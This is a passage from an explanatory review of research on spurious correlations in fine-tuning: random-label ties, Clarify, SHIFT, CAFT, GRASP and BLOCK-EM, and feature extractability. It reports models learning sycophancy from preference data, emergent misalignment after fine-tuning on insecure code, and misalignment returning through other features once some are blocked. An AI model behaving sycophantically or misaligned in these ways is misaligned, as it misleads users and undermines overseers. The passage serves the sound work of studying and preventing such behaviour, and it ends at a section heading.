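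If a person prefers a false answer because it is agreeable, the label is wrong, and the model is learning a preference that is really in the data. The theory about correct labels covers a different case. Users are often right, so accurate answers will tend to agree with them more often than inaccurate ones. Even a judge who cares only about accuracy would then prefer answers that agree with the user more often than the rejected ones do, and the model would learn to give agreement more weight.

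*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational and notes that it is often unclear whether the increase in agreement comes from the learned reward, the optimisation method or both. Some of this tendency also predates preference training, since Gupta and colleagues could bring out cue-following in a pretrained model with very little fine-tuning. Human feedback may therefore strengthen the tendency more often than it creates it.

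Spurious correlations in the data can also affect other forms of fine-tuning. Shuieh and colleagues found mixed results for SFT, DPO and KTO, but these may understate the effect, because a model can be accurate even when it gives weight to a spurious feature. In the example of quality and length, the model ranks every training pair correctly even though it rewards padding.

### Ties with random labels

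Moya and colleagues propose reducing spurious weights by adding ties, or pairs of answers of equal quality. They pick the "winner" of each tie at random and leave the loss function unchanged.

Consider a tie in which one answer is a unit longer than the other. The difference in quality is zero, so the longer answer's margin m is just the weight on length. If the random label favours the longer answer, this weight rises by η σ(−m). If it favours the shorter one, the weight falls by η σ(m). For a weight of 0.55, that is a rise of 0.37η or a fall of 0.63η, because the loss penalises a confident mistake more than it rewards a correct guess. The average change is:

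average change in weight = −(η/2) tanh(m/2)

This has the opposite sign to the weight, and is zero when the weight is zero. Ties therefore push the weight on length towards zero. They do not change the weight on quality, since the two answers do not differ in quality. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use a formula of this kind to pick the most useful ties.

In the example, ties would eventually reduce the weight on length to zero. The ordinary pairs affect the weights less and less as the model becomes more confident about them, but the ties keep shrinking the weight on length as long as any remains.

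For the general linear model, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues prove a limit on how much spurious weight remains. The proof keeps the assumption of small margins and adds a technical condition. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the data, and let λ and τ be the variance of the spurious differences in ordinary pairs and in ties. If all spurious features vary equally and independently within each kind of pair, then:

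remaining weight / original weight ≤ αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)τ)

If 30% of the pairs are ties and their spurious features vary five times as much as in ordinary pairs, at most 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5) = 32% of the weight remains.

Ties also helped the neural network in the experiment above. When they made up 25% of the data, accuracy with the correlation reversed rose from about 25% to about 70% once the training set reached 32,000 pairs. They had little visible effect in small training sets.

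The test closest to practice had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, choose the better of two hotels from written descriptions. A program judged the hotels by features such as price, star rating and distance from the user's destination. Seven other features, including street number, lobby size and building age, correlated almost perfectly with a hotel's true value in the training data but did not affect it. Moya and colleagues trained the model with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with enough added ties to make up 30% of the total. In one version of the ties, a random hotel in each pair got the best spurious features and the other got the worst. In another, the two hotels were nearly equal, and the spurious features still followed the slight difference in value between them.

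| Training data | Accuracy with correlation kept | With correlation removed | With correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that kept the correlation | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that broke the correlation | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both versions added the same number of pairs, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference between 77% and 87%. In a separate run, training on a set with just 10% ties raised accuracy on the reversed test by 11 points.

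A model that ignored the spurious features should do equally well whether the correlation is removed or reversed, but the model with the best ties in the table scored 83% when it was removed and 87% when it was reversed. That model may have come to slightly prefer hotels with worse spurious features, or the two tests may differ in some other way.

The experiment also does not show how much of the problem DPO created. Llama may have learned in pretraining that newer buildings and larger lobbies go with better hotels. The experiment included no human judgements, and the researchers measured only the model's answers.

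### The case for varied or paired data

A defender of the hopeful view could accept all of this and reply that the fault lies in unbalanced data, which developers can fix. The example supports this reply, because length would gain no weight if winners were longer in exactly half of the pairs at every level of quality difference.

Such data is hard to get. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use causal inference to work out what a varied dataset must contain. Every combination of the features that matter has to be possible. If professional questions almost always get formal answers, the data contains very little evidence of whether people would like an informal answer to a professional question. Separating the effects of such strongly correlated features takes a lot of data, and if two features always occur together, no amount is enough.

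Spurious correlations can also come from who writes the prompts. Medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users, get answers full of jargon, and are more likely to like them. A reward model trained on their choices might learn to score jargon higher in answers to specialised questions, whoever asks them. More prompts from the same experts would not correct this.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend interventions in which researchers change a chosen feature of an answer and collect new judgements. This produces the counterexamples that the hopeful view calls for, but only if researchers suspect the right feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* also warns that correcting one bias at a time can shift optimisation pressure towards others. If a reward model stops rewarding length, a language model may learn to raise its reward through flattery or formatting instead.

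*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* therefore treats wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as one problem. It changes the reward model's training objective instead of adding data for each.

Ties have an advantage because nobody needs to identify the spurious feature. As long as some tied pairs differ in that feature, random labels will push its weight towards zero.

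Deliberately one-sided pairs work faster but can overcorrect. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a method for teaching language models new facts, handles ties by always preferring the response without the style that winners tend to have. It weights these pairs to make the average style difference over the whole dataset exactly zero at the start of training, so the first training step doesn't change the model's style.

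Later training steps may overcorrect. In the example of quality and length, the ordinary pairs would lose influence as the model became confident about them, while the one-sided ties would continue to favour the shorter answer, pushing the weight on length below zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues may have seen a similar effect when their one-sided pairs made reward models penalise lists too heavily.

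Random labels avoid this problem, but someone still has to recognise when answers are equally good. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers' post about their work, a reader objected that weakening the correlation in the dataset seemed like cheating. The researchers replied that ties are an especially easy way to change a dataset.

The reader then raised the harder problem that judges can see only whether an answer looks good, and careful judges may be fooled by many of the same things as hasty ones. The researchers agreed that ties chosen by careful judges can reduce the model's reliance on whatever fools hasty judges, but cannot correct its reliance on things that fool the careful judges too.

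The linear model shows what happens when the judges are biased. Suppose they call two answers equal when the longer one is actually worse by an amount d. Training on these ties pushes the margin between the two answers to zero:

(weight on length) − d × (weight on quality) = 0

The weight on length then settles at d times the weight on quality instead of at zero. Ties do not remove a bias that affected which pairs the judges called ties.

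### Where the linear model may fail

These calculations treat a model as a fixed list of features with adjustable weights. That may be a reasonable approximation for DPO, since *Rewriting or Reweighting?* reports that DPO changed the directions associated with a behaviour only a little. However, the DPO training in that paper also had little effect on behaviour. The approximation is less suitable for SFT, which changed the directions more.

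The assumption of small margins is also restrictive. A margin of 1 means that the model gives the winner a probability of 73%, and reward models often give the winner of an easy pair a much higher probability. The network and hotel experiments had larger margins and still showed the predicted pattern, so the general conclusion does not seem to depend on the assumption, though the exact formulas do.

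A more serious problem is that a linear model applies one weight for length to every input, while a neural network can reward length in some contexts and not in others. People sometimes want this, since the best length for a summary is different from the best length for a story. But a network could also learn to ignore length on inputs that resemble the ties and continue to reward it everywhere else, like the correction in the pessimistic view that switches off on unfamiliar inputs. The hotel experiment could not detect this, because the ties and the test questions were about the same kinds of hotels. A stronger test would train on ties about hotels and then check whether the model still relied on spurious features when comparing, say, restaurants or job applicants.

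## The view that people should give feedback on concepts, not only on outputs

A person who picks the better of two answers provides at most one bit of information. The person may know what is wrong with the other answer, but the choice doesn't record it. On this view, people should also be able to name the feature at fault, and developers should use that information in training.

In the two-feature example, if someone points out that the background is irrelevant, the developer can set its weight to zero without collecting balanced images. Naming the feature helps even more when the correlation holds in every training example, because then the developer can't tell from the labels alone whether the model should use the bird or the background.

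Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, argue that a remedy should work even then, since a feature is spurious because people don't want the model to use it, not because it predicts the labels badly. They also cite a concern that human feedback could produce such a case if training gives the same rewards to behaviour that people approve of as to behaviour that is actually desirable.

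Giving feedback on concepts is difficult because people name concepts in words, while a model encodes them in activations. Developers have tried several ways to connect the two.

### Describing a model's mistakes in words

Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, built a system that lets non-experts correct an image classifier. It uses CLIP, a pretrained network that represents images and text in the same space and can therefore measure how well a phrase fits an image. The classifier is a single linear layer on top of CLIP's frozen image features. The correction has five steps:

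1. The interface shows labelled images of one class that were not used for training, with the classifier's correct predictions on the left and its mistakes on the right.
2. The user looks for a difference and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it", for example with "forest".
3. CLIP scores each image by its similarity to the phrase. A threshold then separates images that have the feature from those that don't.
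4. The interface rates the phrase from 0 to 1 by how well this split predicts the classifier's mistakes. The user can try other phrases.
5. The system splits the training images of that class in the same way and retrains the last layer to minimise the larger of the two groups' average losses.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so the model can perform badly on a small group. The last step prevents this by giving more weight to whichever group the model handles worse. It resembles the last-layer refit of Kirichenko and colleagues, but it uses a phrase instead of background labels and needs no new images.

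In the user study, 26 people with some programming experience corrected classifiers for Waterbirds and for CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and gender was the spurious feature. They took an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. The table gives accuracy on the worst group:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4% | 31.1% |
| Ordinary, with classes balanced | 48.6% | 65.8% |
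| Clarify, average participant | 69.8% | 83.7% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| Last-layer refit with labels for the spurious feature | 78.7% | 90.6% |

The gain on CelebA is large for so little work. On Waterbirds it is modest, and average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 84.1%. The results are somewhat optimistic because they use each participant's phrase that led to the best worst-group accuracy. Finding that phrase requires the background labels that Clarify is meant to replace. In normal use, the system would keep the phrase that best predicted mistakes, which might work less well. Some participants wrote phrases such as "birds" or "wings", which describe the class rather than the spurious feature.

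Lee and colleagues also used Clarify themselves on ImageNet and found 31 spurious correlations that they believe were previously unknown. For example, the classifier recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the harder groups from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Retraining did not help when they instead used the top keyword from an automatic method, which often proposed keywords close to the class itself, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep. However, the researchers had also seen automatically suggested keywords while using Clarify, so part of their contribution was choosing among them.

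Clarify stops the classifier from using a feature but doesn't remove it, since the frozen layers still encode the background. Nobody has to suspect the feature beforehand, but it must cause visible mistakes in the labelled images. If every bird stood on its usual background, the classifier might make no mistakes for the user to inspect. The user must also describe the problem briefly, and CLIP must match that description to the right images.

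People can also name a feature to focus on or ignore when they use a model. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs With Adaptive Feature Specification*, fine-tuned language models on examples paired with instructions to focus on one feature or ignore another. If the instruction was to focus on the spurious feature, the correct response was the answer that usually goes with it. The model therefore keeps both features, and the user chooses between them. It also learned to follow such instructions for some features absent from the training data. The user only has to write a sentence, but developers need training examples labeled for the spurious features.

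### Picking out irrelevant features by hand

Marks and colleagues designed a method called SHIFT for training data that contains no counterexamples to a spurious correlation. They tested it with a training set of short professional biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to distinguish the two professions. On a balanced test set, the classifier identified the profession correctly only 61.9% of the time, and its predictions matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

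SHIFT first looks for the sparse autoencoder features that most affect the classifier. The effect of a feature with activity f on the classifier's error m is the change in m when f is set to zero. Computing this separately for every feature would be slow, so the researchers estimated it from gradients. The simplest estimate is:

effect ≈ −f × ∂m/∂f

They used a more accurate version that averages the gradient over ten values of f. This gave them 67 influential features. They read the texts that activated each one most strongly and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote words associated with women. They then set those 55 to zero and retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies. They later repeated the procedure on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, where they judged 43 of 46 features irrelevant:

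| Classifier | Pythia, all | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, all | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Irrelevant features set to zero | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Classifier then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

Setting the same number of random features to zero had almost no effect, so the human judgements mattered. Gender still predicted profession perfectly in the retraining data, yet after retraining the classifiers' answers matched gender only about 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. If the remaining activations had still made gender easy to use, the classifiers would probably have relied on it again.

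*SHIFT relies on token level features to de bias Bias in Bios*, an online critique, argues that this test was too easy. It deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and trained a classifier on an early layer of the same small model. This classifier reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% on the worst group, without any autoencoder. Setting ten features to zero at the start of the network, where they correspond to individual words, gave 85.6% accuracy, nearly as high as the 88.5% with all 55. So SHIFT may have worked mainly by deleting gendered words, and it might fail on a concept such as sycophancy, which is not tied to particular words.

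SHIFT still has an advantage over deleting words, because a person can discover that gender is the problem by reading the features instead of having to know it beforehand. This takes moderate effort, a few dozen judgements per classifier, but somebody must first train autoencoders for the model. SHIFT deletes the chosen features from the computation instead of teaching the model to ignore them, and the researchers did not test whether gender was still encoded in some other form.

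### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), a method from 2025, applies the same idea while a language model is learning. It has three steps:

1. Find candidate directions in the model's activations, either with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. This uses only the training data or a fine-tuned model's answers to general prompts.
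2. Have a person or another model read the texts that activate each direction and decide which directions represent unwanted concepts.
3. Fine-tune the original model while deleting those directions from its activations, using the same formula as amnesic probing.

Once a direction is deleted, the model cannot use it to lower its error. In the two-feature example, if g is always zero, training can only put weight on b, even when the background predicts the label perfectly.

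The researchers tested CAFT on two multiple-choice tasks in which a spurious correlation held in all the training examples. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, but the pronoun's gender also correlated with the profession mentioned in the sentence. In the other, each prompt contained two questions, each with its own set of answers, and the model had to learn which question to ignore. When the test data reversed the correlation, models with ordinary fine-tuning failed the pronoun task and most versions of the two-question task. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. It failed in one version that paired a question about verb agreement with one about pronouns, because the researchers could not find separate directions for two similar grammatical concepts.

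CAFT also reduced emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure code. With directions from principal component analysis, misalignment fell by a factor of 18 in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and by a factor of 6 in a Mistral model with 24 billion. Both models could still write insecure code. Models trained on fewer examples without CAFT were more misaligned than CAFT models with the same ability to write insecure code, so CAFT did more than slow down learning.

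The choice of concepts matters here too, since directions the researchers selected by meaning worked better than random ones. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports a similar result for a medical language model. Blocking features related to artifacts in the data improved its predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

CAFT takes more human effort than Clarify because interpreting the directions is slow. Having a model do it saved time but was less reliable. CAFT's developers also expect that examples of good behaviour, when available, would work better against emergent misalignment. That fits the earlier result that about 120 such examples repaired GPT-4o. CAFT is more useful when nobody can supply counterexamples. The experiments used fixed training answers, not human preferences, and measured the models' outputs.

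### Blocking a confounder without labels

CAFT needs someone to judge each direction, and deleting a direction can also remove information that the model uses legitimately. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRASP, which is designed to avoid both problems.

Proponents of this view start from how people assemble fine-tuning data. The insecure code that made models misaligned came from a prompt that asked for vulnerabilities hidden the way a malicious programmer would hide them. The intention behind the prompt is a confounder, a common cause of both the examples' subject (insecure code) and their malicious character. An earlier experiment supports this account, because the same kind of code did not cause misalignment when it was presented as teaching material.

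GRASP uses LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that leaves each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction ΔW to it:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and save each ΔW.
2. For each ΔW, find the input direction v and output direction u that account for the largest part of the change. These are its top singular vectors.
3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the original model, subtracting from every gradient G the part that would change this connection: G − (uᵀGv) uvᵀ.

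The reasoning is that the confounder pushes every example's gradient the same way, so its contributions add up. A complex task consists of many subtasks that push in different directions. Let S be the average strength of the confounder's push, T the size of the average task gradient and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the overlap between the directions they find and the confounder's true directions is at least:

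1 − 2T / (S√r) − sampling noise

An overlap of 1 is a perfect match, and the noise shrinks as the dataset grows. If the confounder's push is five times as strong as the task's and the task has 16 directions, the overlap is at least 1 − 2/(5 × 4) = 0.9 before accounting for noise. If the task is simple or the confounder is weak, the formula guarantees nothing, and GRASP might block part of the task instead of the confounder.

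They tested it on three datasets. For the first two, the table shows the share of coherent answers that were misaligned. For the third, it shows the average political lean of answers on topics unrelated to finance, from 0 (left) to 1 (right).

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect, ordinary | Unwanted effect, GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
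| Bad medical advice | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning Reddit posts about finance | 0.473 | 0.397 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

The result for insecure code is the strongest. For medical advice, the percentages come from about 800 answers, so GRASP reduced the number of misaligned ones from roughly 22 to 4. CAFT, which deletes the same kind of direction from the activations, left about 10 but scored higher on the task (2.85), so neither method was clearly better. In the Reddit experiment, the model scored 1.69 on financial content before any fine-tuning, with a political lean of 0.336. GRASP limited the damage from fine-tuning on the Reddit data, but the model would have performed better without that data.

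GRASP needs the least human effort of these methods and can catch a correlation that nobody has noticed, if that correlation dominates the training signal. Someone should still check what the direction represents. The researchers also chose datasets that seemed to meet their assumptions.

A more basic limit is that GRASP only stops fine-tuning from adding new reliance on a feature. By design, it keeps whatever the pretrained model already does with that feature. If the model learned a spurious correlation in pretraining, the correlation will already fit the model's predictions during fine-tuning, so it will probably not produce the largest change in the weights. GRASP therefore addresses spurious correlations introduced by the fine-tuning data more than the question Kirk and Krueger asked.

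### Concepts spread over several directions

Suppose the network in the bird example encodes the background twice, as two features g₁ and g₂ that always agree. Deleting g₁ during fine-tuning achieves nothing if training can give g₂ the whole weight of 2.9. The outputs would be the same as before, but a developer who checked only g₁ would think the problem was solved.

Language models may have such duplicates. *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* describes a direction from one misaligned model that could also reduce misalignment in models fine-tuned on other data. But when the researchers caused misalignment with a minimal LoRA adapter, the model learned a direction almost perpendicular to the first (cosine similarity 0.04). The researchers found signs that the two directions share some relevant component and have similar effects later in the network.

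Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, observed what may be the same problem during training. They picked out features of Llama 3.1 8B that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned version when steered the opposite way. They then fine-tuned the original model with an added penalty. For a feature that promotes misalignment, with activity z in the model being trained and z₀ in the original, it is:

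penalty = max(0, z − z₀)²

The penalty applies only when fine-tuning makes the feature more active than it was originally, so, like GRASP, it leaves the model's existing use of the feature unchanged. With features found using bad financial advice, the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six subjects, but it also slightly reduced coherence and task performance. Misalignment returned when training continued for much longer. Tests suggested that the model had begun to produce it through other features or layers.

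Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw misalignment return in a similar way when they blocked a direction calculated from labelled good and bad answers. It was 0.6% after one pass through the data and 3.3% after two. With GRASP's own directions, it was still 0.0% after three passes. In the medical model, they confirmed that the final weight changes contained almost nothing along the blocked directions. The block therefore held, but the model could still have learned misalignment in another way.

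Blocking more directions would close more of these routes, but might also remove useful information. For example, when the SHIFT researchers set 43 features to zero in Gemma, accuracy was only 76% until they retrained the classifier. With CAFT, too, the model may encode an unwanted concept partly outside the deleted directions, or learn a different spurious correlation that nobody thought to delete.

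### Finding unwanted concepts in preference data

The methods above mostly correct models trained on fixed answers. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) applies concept feedback to preference data. It uses a sparse autoencoder and statistical tests to find concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, then shows these concepts to a user, who decides which ones the model should learn. The user only has to recognise a concept as unwanted when it appears in the list, not suspect it in advance.

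Their theory treats the reward r as a sum of contributions from separate concepts. If s measures how strongly an answer expresses an unwanted concept, the developer can train on a corrected reward:

r′ = r − λs

In the example of quality and length, the first training step gave length a weight of 0.25. If s is length, a correction with λ = 0.25 would cancel that weight exactly, but with λ = 0.5 the weight would become −0.25 and the reward would penalise long answers. When people name a concept, the developer therefore learns what to correct but not by how much. Labelling ties at random avoids this choice and does not require anyone to name the feature.

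Bhalla and colleagues describe three other ways to stop the model from learning a concept. One is to remove training examples whose preference the concept explains. Another is to add an instruction that asks for the concept during training, such as a request for a cheerful tone. The model can then learn to link the cheerfulness to the instruction, which is absent when people use the model. The last is to steer the activations towards the concept during training. Because steering already makes the answers cheerful, training does less to make the model itself more cheerful.

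To test these methods, the researchers planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of both the SFT and DPO data, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on it. All four methods made the traits much less common than they were after DPO on the same data without correction. Removing data was less reliable for traits that affect a whole answer. The researchers knew which traits they had planted and could prepare a direction for each, so the experiment tests only the correction, not the search for unknown concepts.

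The search found a problem in Dolci, a public preference dataset. Training on it made a model easier to talk into harmful answers than the SFT version it started from. A user could catch such a problem before training only if the autoencoder has a feature for the concept and the user understands its description. The planted traits were either new to the model or strengthened by the poisoned data, so the experiment, like the one with GRASP, is about preventing a model from learning something unwanted, not about correcting what it learned in pretraining.

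## What decides which feature the fine-tuned model relies on

The five views differ first on what a model does when two features both fit the feedback. In one puzzling example, BERT was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It then accepted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. Shared words were an imperfect guide even in the training data, where 10% of the examples with this overlap were counterexamples. Yet a probe of BERT's activations could identify who did what to whom with more than 90% accuracy.

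Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, asked why a model would rely on a spurious feature when it also encodes a more reliable one. They proposed that the outcome depends on extractability, which is how easily the pretrained model can learn to detect each feature, and evidence, which is how often the fine-tuning data contradicts the spurious feature.

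### Extractability and evidence

The final accuracy of a probe is a poor measure of extractability, because with enough training data a probe may detect an easy feature and a hard one equally well. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that also counts the effort of getting there. Imagine that two people have a model's activations for 1,000 texts, but only the sender knows which texts contain the feature. The sender has to pass on these labels in as few bits as possible:

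1. Both people train the same probe on the labels that the receiver already has.
2. The probe predicts the next batch of labels. If it gives the correct label a probability of q, sending that label takes −log₂ q bits.
3. They add the new labels to the training set and repeat until the receiver has all of them.

The total number of bits is the minimum description length (MDL). At first the probe can only guess, so q is 0.5 and each label costs 1 bit. Once q reaches 0.99, a label costs only 0.0145 bits. Suppose the probe reaches that level after 100 labels for an easy feature and after 800 for a hard one:

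easy feature: 100 + 900 × 0.0145 = 113 bits

hard feature: 800 + 200 × 0.0145 = 803 bits

Both probes end up equally accurate, but the hard feature has an MDL seven times as high and is therefore less extractable. To compare two features, Lovering and colleagues divide one MDL by the other:

relative extractability = MDL of spurious feature / MDL of intended feature

A ratio above 1 means the intended feature is the easier one. Training also changes all of the model's parameters, not only those of a probe on top, so this version measures how quickly the model itself learns to detect a feature.

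In these experiments each feature is either present or absent, and the intended feature alone determines the right answer. Evidence is the share p of training examples that have the spurious feature but not the intended one, which makes them counterexamples to the spurious correlation. Half of the remaining examples have both features and half have neither.

Lovering and colleagues tested four pretrained language models, and an older kind of network for comparison, on telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one task, the intended feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the sentence began with a word such as "often". Rules generated the sentences and their labels, without human feedback. For each of 20 pairs of features, they trained on about 2,000 sentences and looked for the smallest p at which the model became almost perfectly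 accurate.

The more extractable the intended feature was relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the models needed (rank correlation −0.82 for BERT and −0.50 for GPT-2). When the intended feature was easier to extract, models tended to use it even if the data contained no counterexamples. BERT could learn every intended feature when there was no competing one, so its failures were not due to an inability to learn them. Lovering and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning may not help if the needed feature is not extractable enough after pretraining. They did not claim that extractability causes the model's choice, because they had not varied it experimentally.

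### Reinforcement learning with GPT-2

RLHF scores the model's own answers instead of giving it correct labels. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the same pattern holds under RLHF.

The starting model was a small version of GPT-2 already trained on film reviews. Each prompt was the opening of a review with a short prefix, and the model had to continue it. The continuation was supposed to be positive if the prompt had the intended feature and negative otherwise. In one task, the intended feature was a high rating and the spurious feature was the word "review" after the rating. A prompt beginning "9/10 review:" therefore calls for a positive continuation, while one beginning "2/10 review:" calls for a negative one and is a counterexample because it has only the spurious feature.

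A second network, which had learned to recognise the sentiment of film reviews, gave each text a score M for how positive it was. The reward was M if the prompt had the intended feature and −M if it did not, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The researchers trained GPT-2 to increase this reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF that limits how much each update changes the model. They then measured the average reward on new prompts with only the spurious feature. The table gives the p at which that reward became high, and what this share would mean in an illustrative set of 10,000 prompts:

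| Intended feature | Spurious feature | Relative extractability | p needed | Counterexamples in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 | 500 |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Dollar sign | Hash sign | 1.33 or 1.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | 0 | 0 |

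(The row with the dollar sign combines two tasks that differ in the order of the signs when both are present.)

The tasks in the top and bottom rows use the same two features with their roles swapped. When the hyphen was the intended feature, GPT-2 learned to use it without counterexamples, but when the hyphen was the spurious feature, the model needed counterexamples in half the data. Since the data and the algorithm were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that which features the pretrained model can easily detect affects what it learns from feedback.

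The thresholds are rough. Cruz and colleagues tried only five values of p (0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5), so the "film" task may need fewer than 100 counterexamples in 10,000. The rating and "film" tasks also had similar relative extractability, with overlapping margins of error, although their thresholds differed by a factor of five. The actual training set had 24,576 prompts, so p values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5 correspond to about 250, 1,200 and 12,300 counterexamples.

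The figure for counting spaces is the least reliable. At p = 0.5, half of the prompts have only the spurious feature and a quarter have neither, and the correct response to both kinds is negative text. A model that always writes negative text is therefore right on 75% of the training prompts and on every test prompt with only the spurious feature. GPT-2 seems to have learned roughly this, since its reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply. It probably learned from the 5,000 counterexamples to stop following the hyphen, but not to count spaces.

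Results were also mixed on prompts with only the intended feature, which never appeared in training. More counterexamples helped in the rating task, but in most of the other tasks they did not reliably produce the right behaviour. The training data cannot rule out the following rule:

write positive text only if both features are present

This rule is correct on every training prompt, however large p is, and wrong on every prompt with only the intended feature. A model that follows it still relies on the spurious feature, so high reward on the counterexamples doesn't show that fine-tuning has removed that reliance. To exclude this rule, the data would also need prompts with only the intended feature, which the balanced sets in the Waterbirds experiment included.

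Cruz and colleagues excluded runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature, reasoning that developers would discard such a model anyway. This exclusion may make the method look more dependable than it is. The results were similar with a larger version of GPT-2 and with toxicity instead of sentiment, but even the larger version is tiny by current standards.

The experiment also didn't use human judgments of the model's answers. A learned reward model scored the sentiment of the text, and a program used the intended feature to decide whether to reward positive or negative sentiment. In RLHF, the reward model may learn the spurious feature too, but this experiment tested only how the language model responds to a reward that always follows the intended feature.

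### Feature strength

In later experiments, researchers defined 37 features of text, such as its language, its tone and whether it contains a lie. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model, to sort passages into two categories that differed in two features at once. In one case, every passage in the first category was code with Spanish text and every passage in the second was English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted them by language. The researchers did this for 663 pairs of features, with the correlation running in both directions for each pair. Another language model wrote the passages, and their features determined the labels.

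They found that they could give each feature a single number, its strength, such that:

log-odds in favour of following A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

This works like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. The researchers calculated the strengths with one pair of features left out, then predicted which feature in that pair the model would follow. They were right for 92% of pairs.

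The strongest features tended to be those visible throughout a passage, such as its language or spelling that replaces letters with digits. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. After training on data in which lies and emotional tone occurred together, the model confidently put a passage full of absurd falsehoods about the tides in the "not emotional" category because its tone was flat. If people want a model to base its answers on truth, but tone fits their feedback equally well, the model will probably rely on tone.

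The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with 21 of the features and other training methods. Models trained with DPO relied on the same feature as those trained with supervised fine-tuning when the two strengths were far apart, and a reward model trained on preferences followed the same ranking. When the strengths were close, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every passage, and repeating a run sometimes changed which feature the model learned.

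These results should be read with some caution because AI tools ran most of the experiments and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

Linear probes trained on the same passages often relied on a different feature from the fine-tuned model, and the two rankings of features had a correlation of only 0.63. A probe that averaged the activations over a whole passage relied on whichever feature changed that average more. Fine-tuned models were more sensitive to small cues, such as one odd string of characters, perhaps because they could learn to attend to them. Activations at the last token, where the model is about to answer, better predicted which features the fine-tuned model relied on (correlation 0.85). A simple probe on a frozen model may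 therefore predict the wrong feature. The minimum description length (MDL) measure of Lovering and colleagues may have worked well partly because they trained the whole model to compute it.

**Instructions.** The researchers also added an instruction to each passage that named one of the features and told the model to ignore everything else. In most cases this made the fine-tuned model rely more on the named feature, even when it would otherwise have relied on the other one. The instruction hardly affected the probes or the activations on the passage itself. Naming a feature seems to change which information the model uses for its answer more than how it represents the text.

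For both fine-tuning and probes, the number of counterexamples mattered rather than their share of the data, p. If that holds generally, p is a misleading measure of how many counterexamples a model needs. A model that needs 100 counterexamples among 10,000 examples would also need about 100 among a million, where p is 0.0001. Cruz and colleagues could not have noticed this because they varied p but kept the training set the same size.

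In another test, the model trained on three of the four combinations of two features, with labels that followed the weaker, intended feature. It then handled the missing combination correctly for 69% of feature pairs. It failed when the difference in strength was above about 12.7, mostly in pairs where the intended feature was something like lying. As with GPT-2, the training data also fit a rule that still used the spurious feature, and such a rule seems to have been easier to learn when the intended feature was much weaker.

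### Larger models

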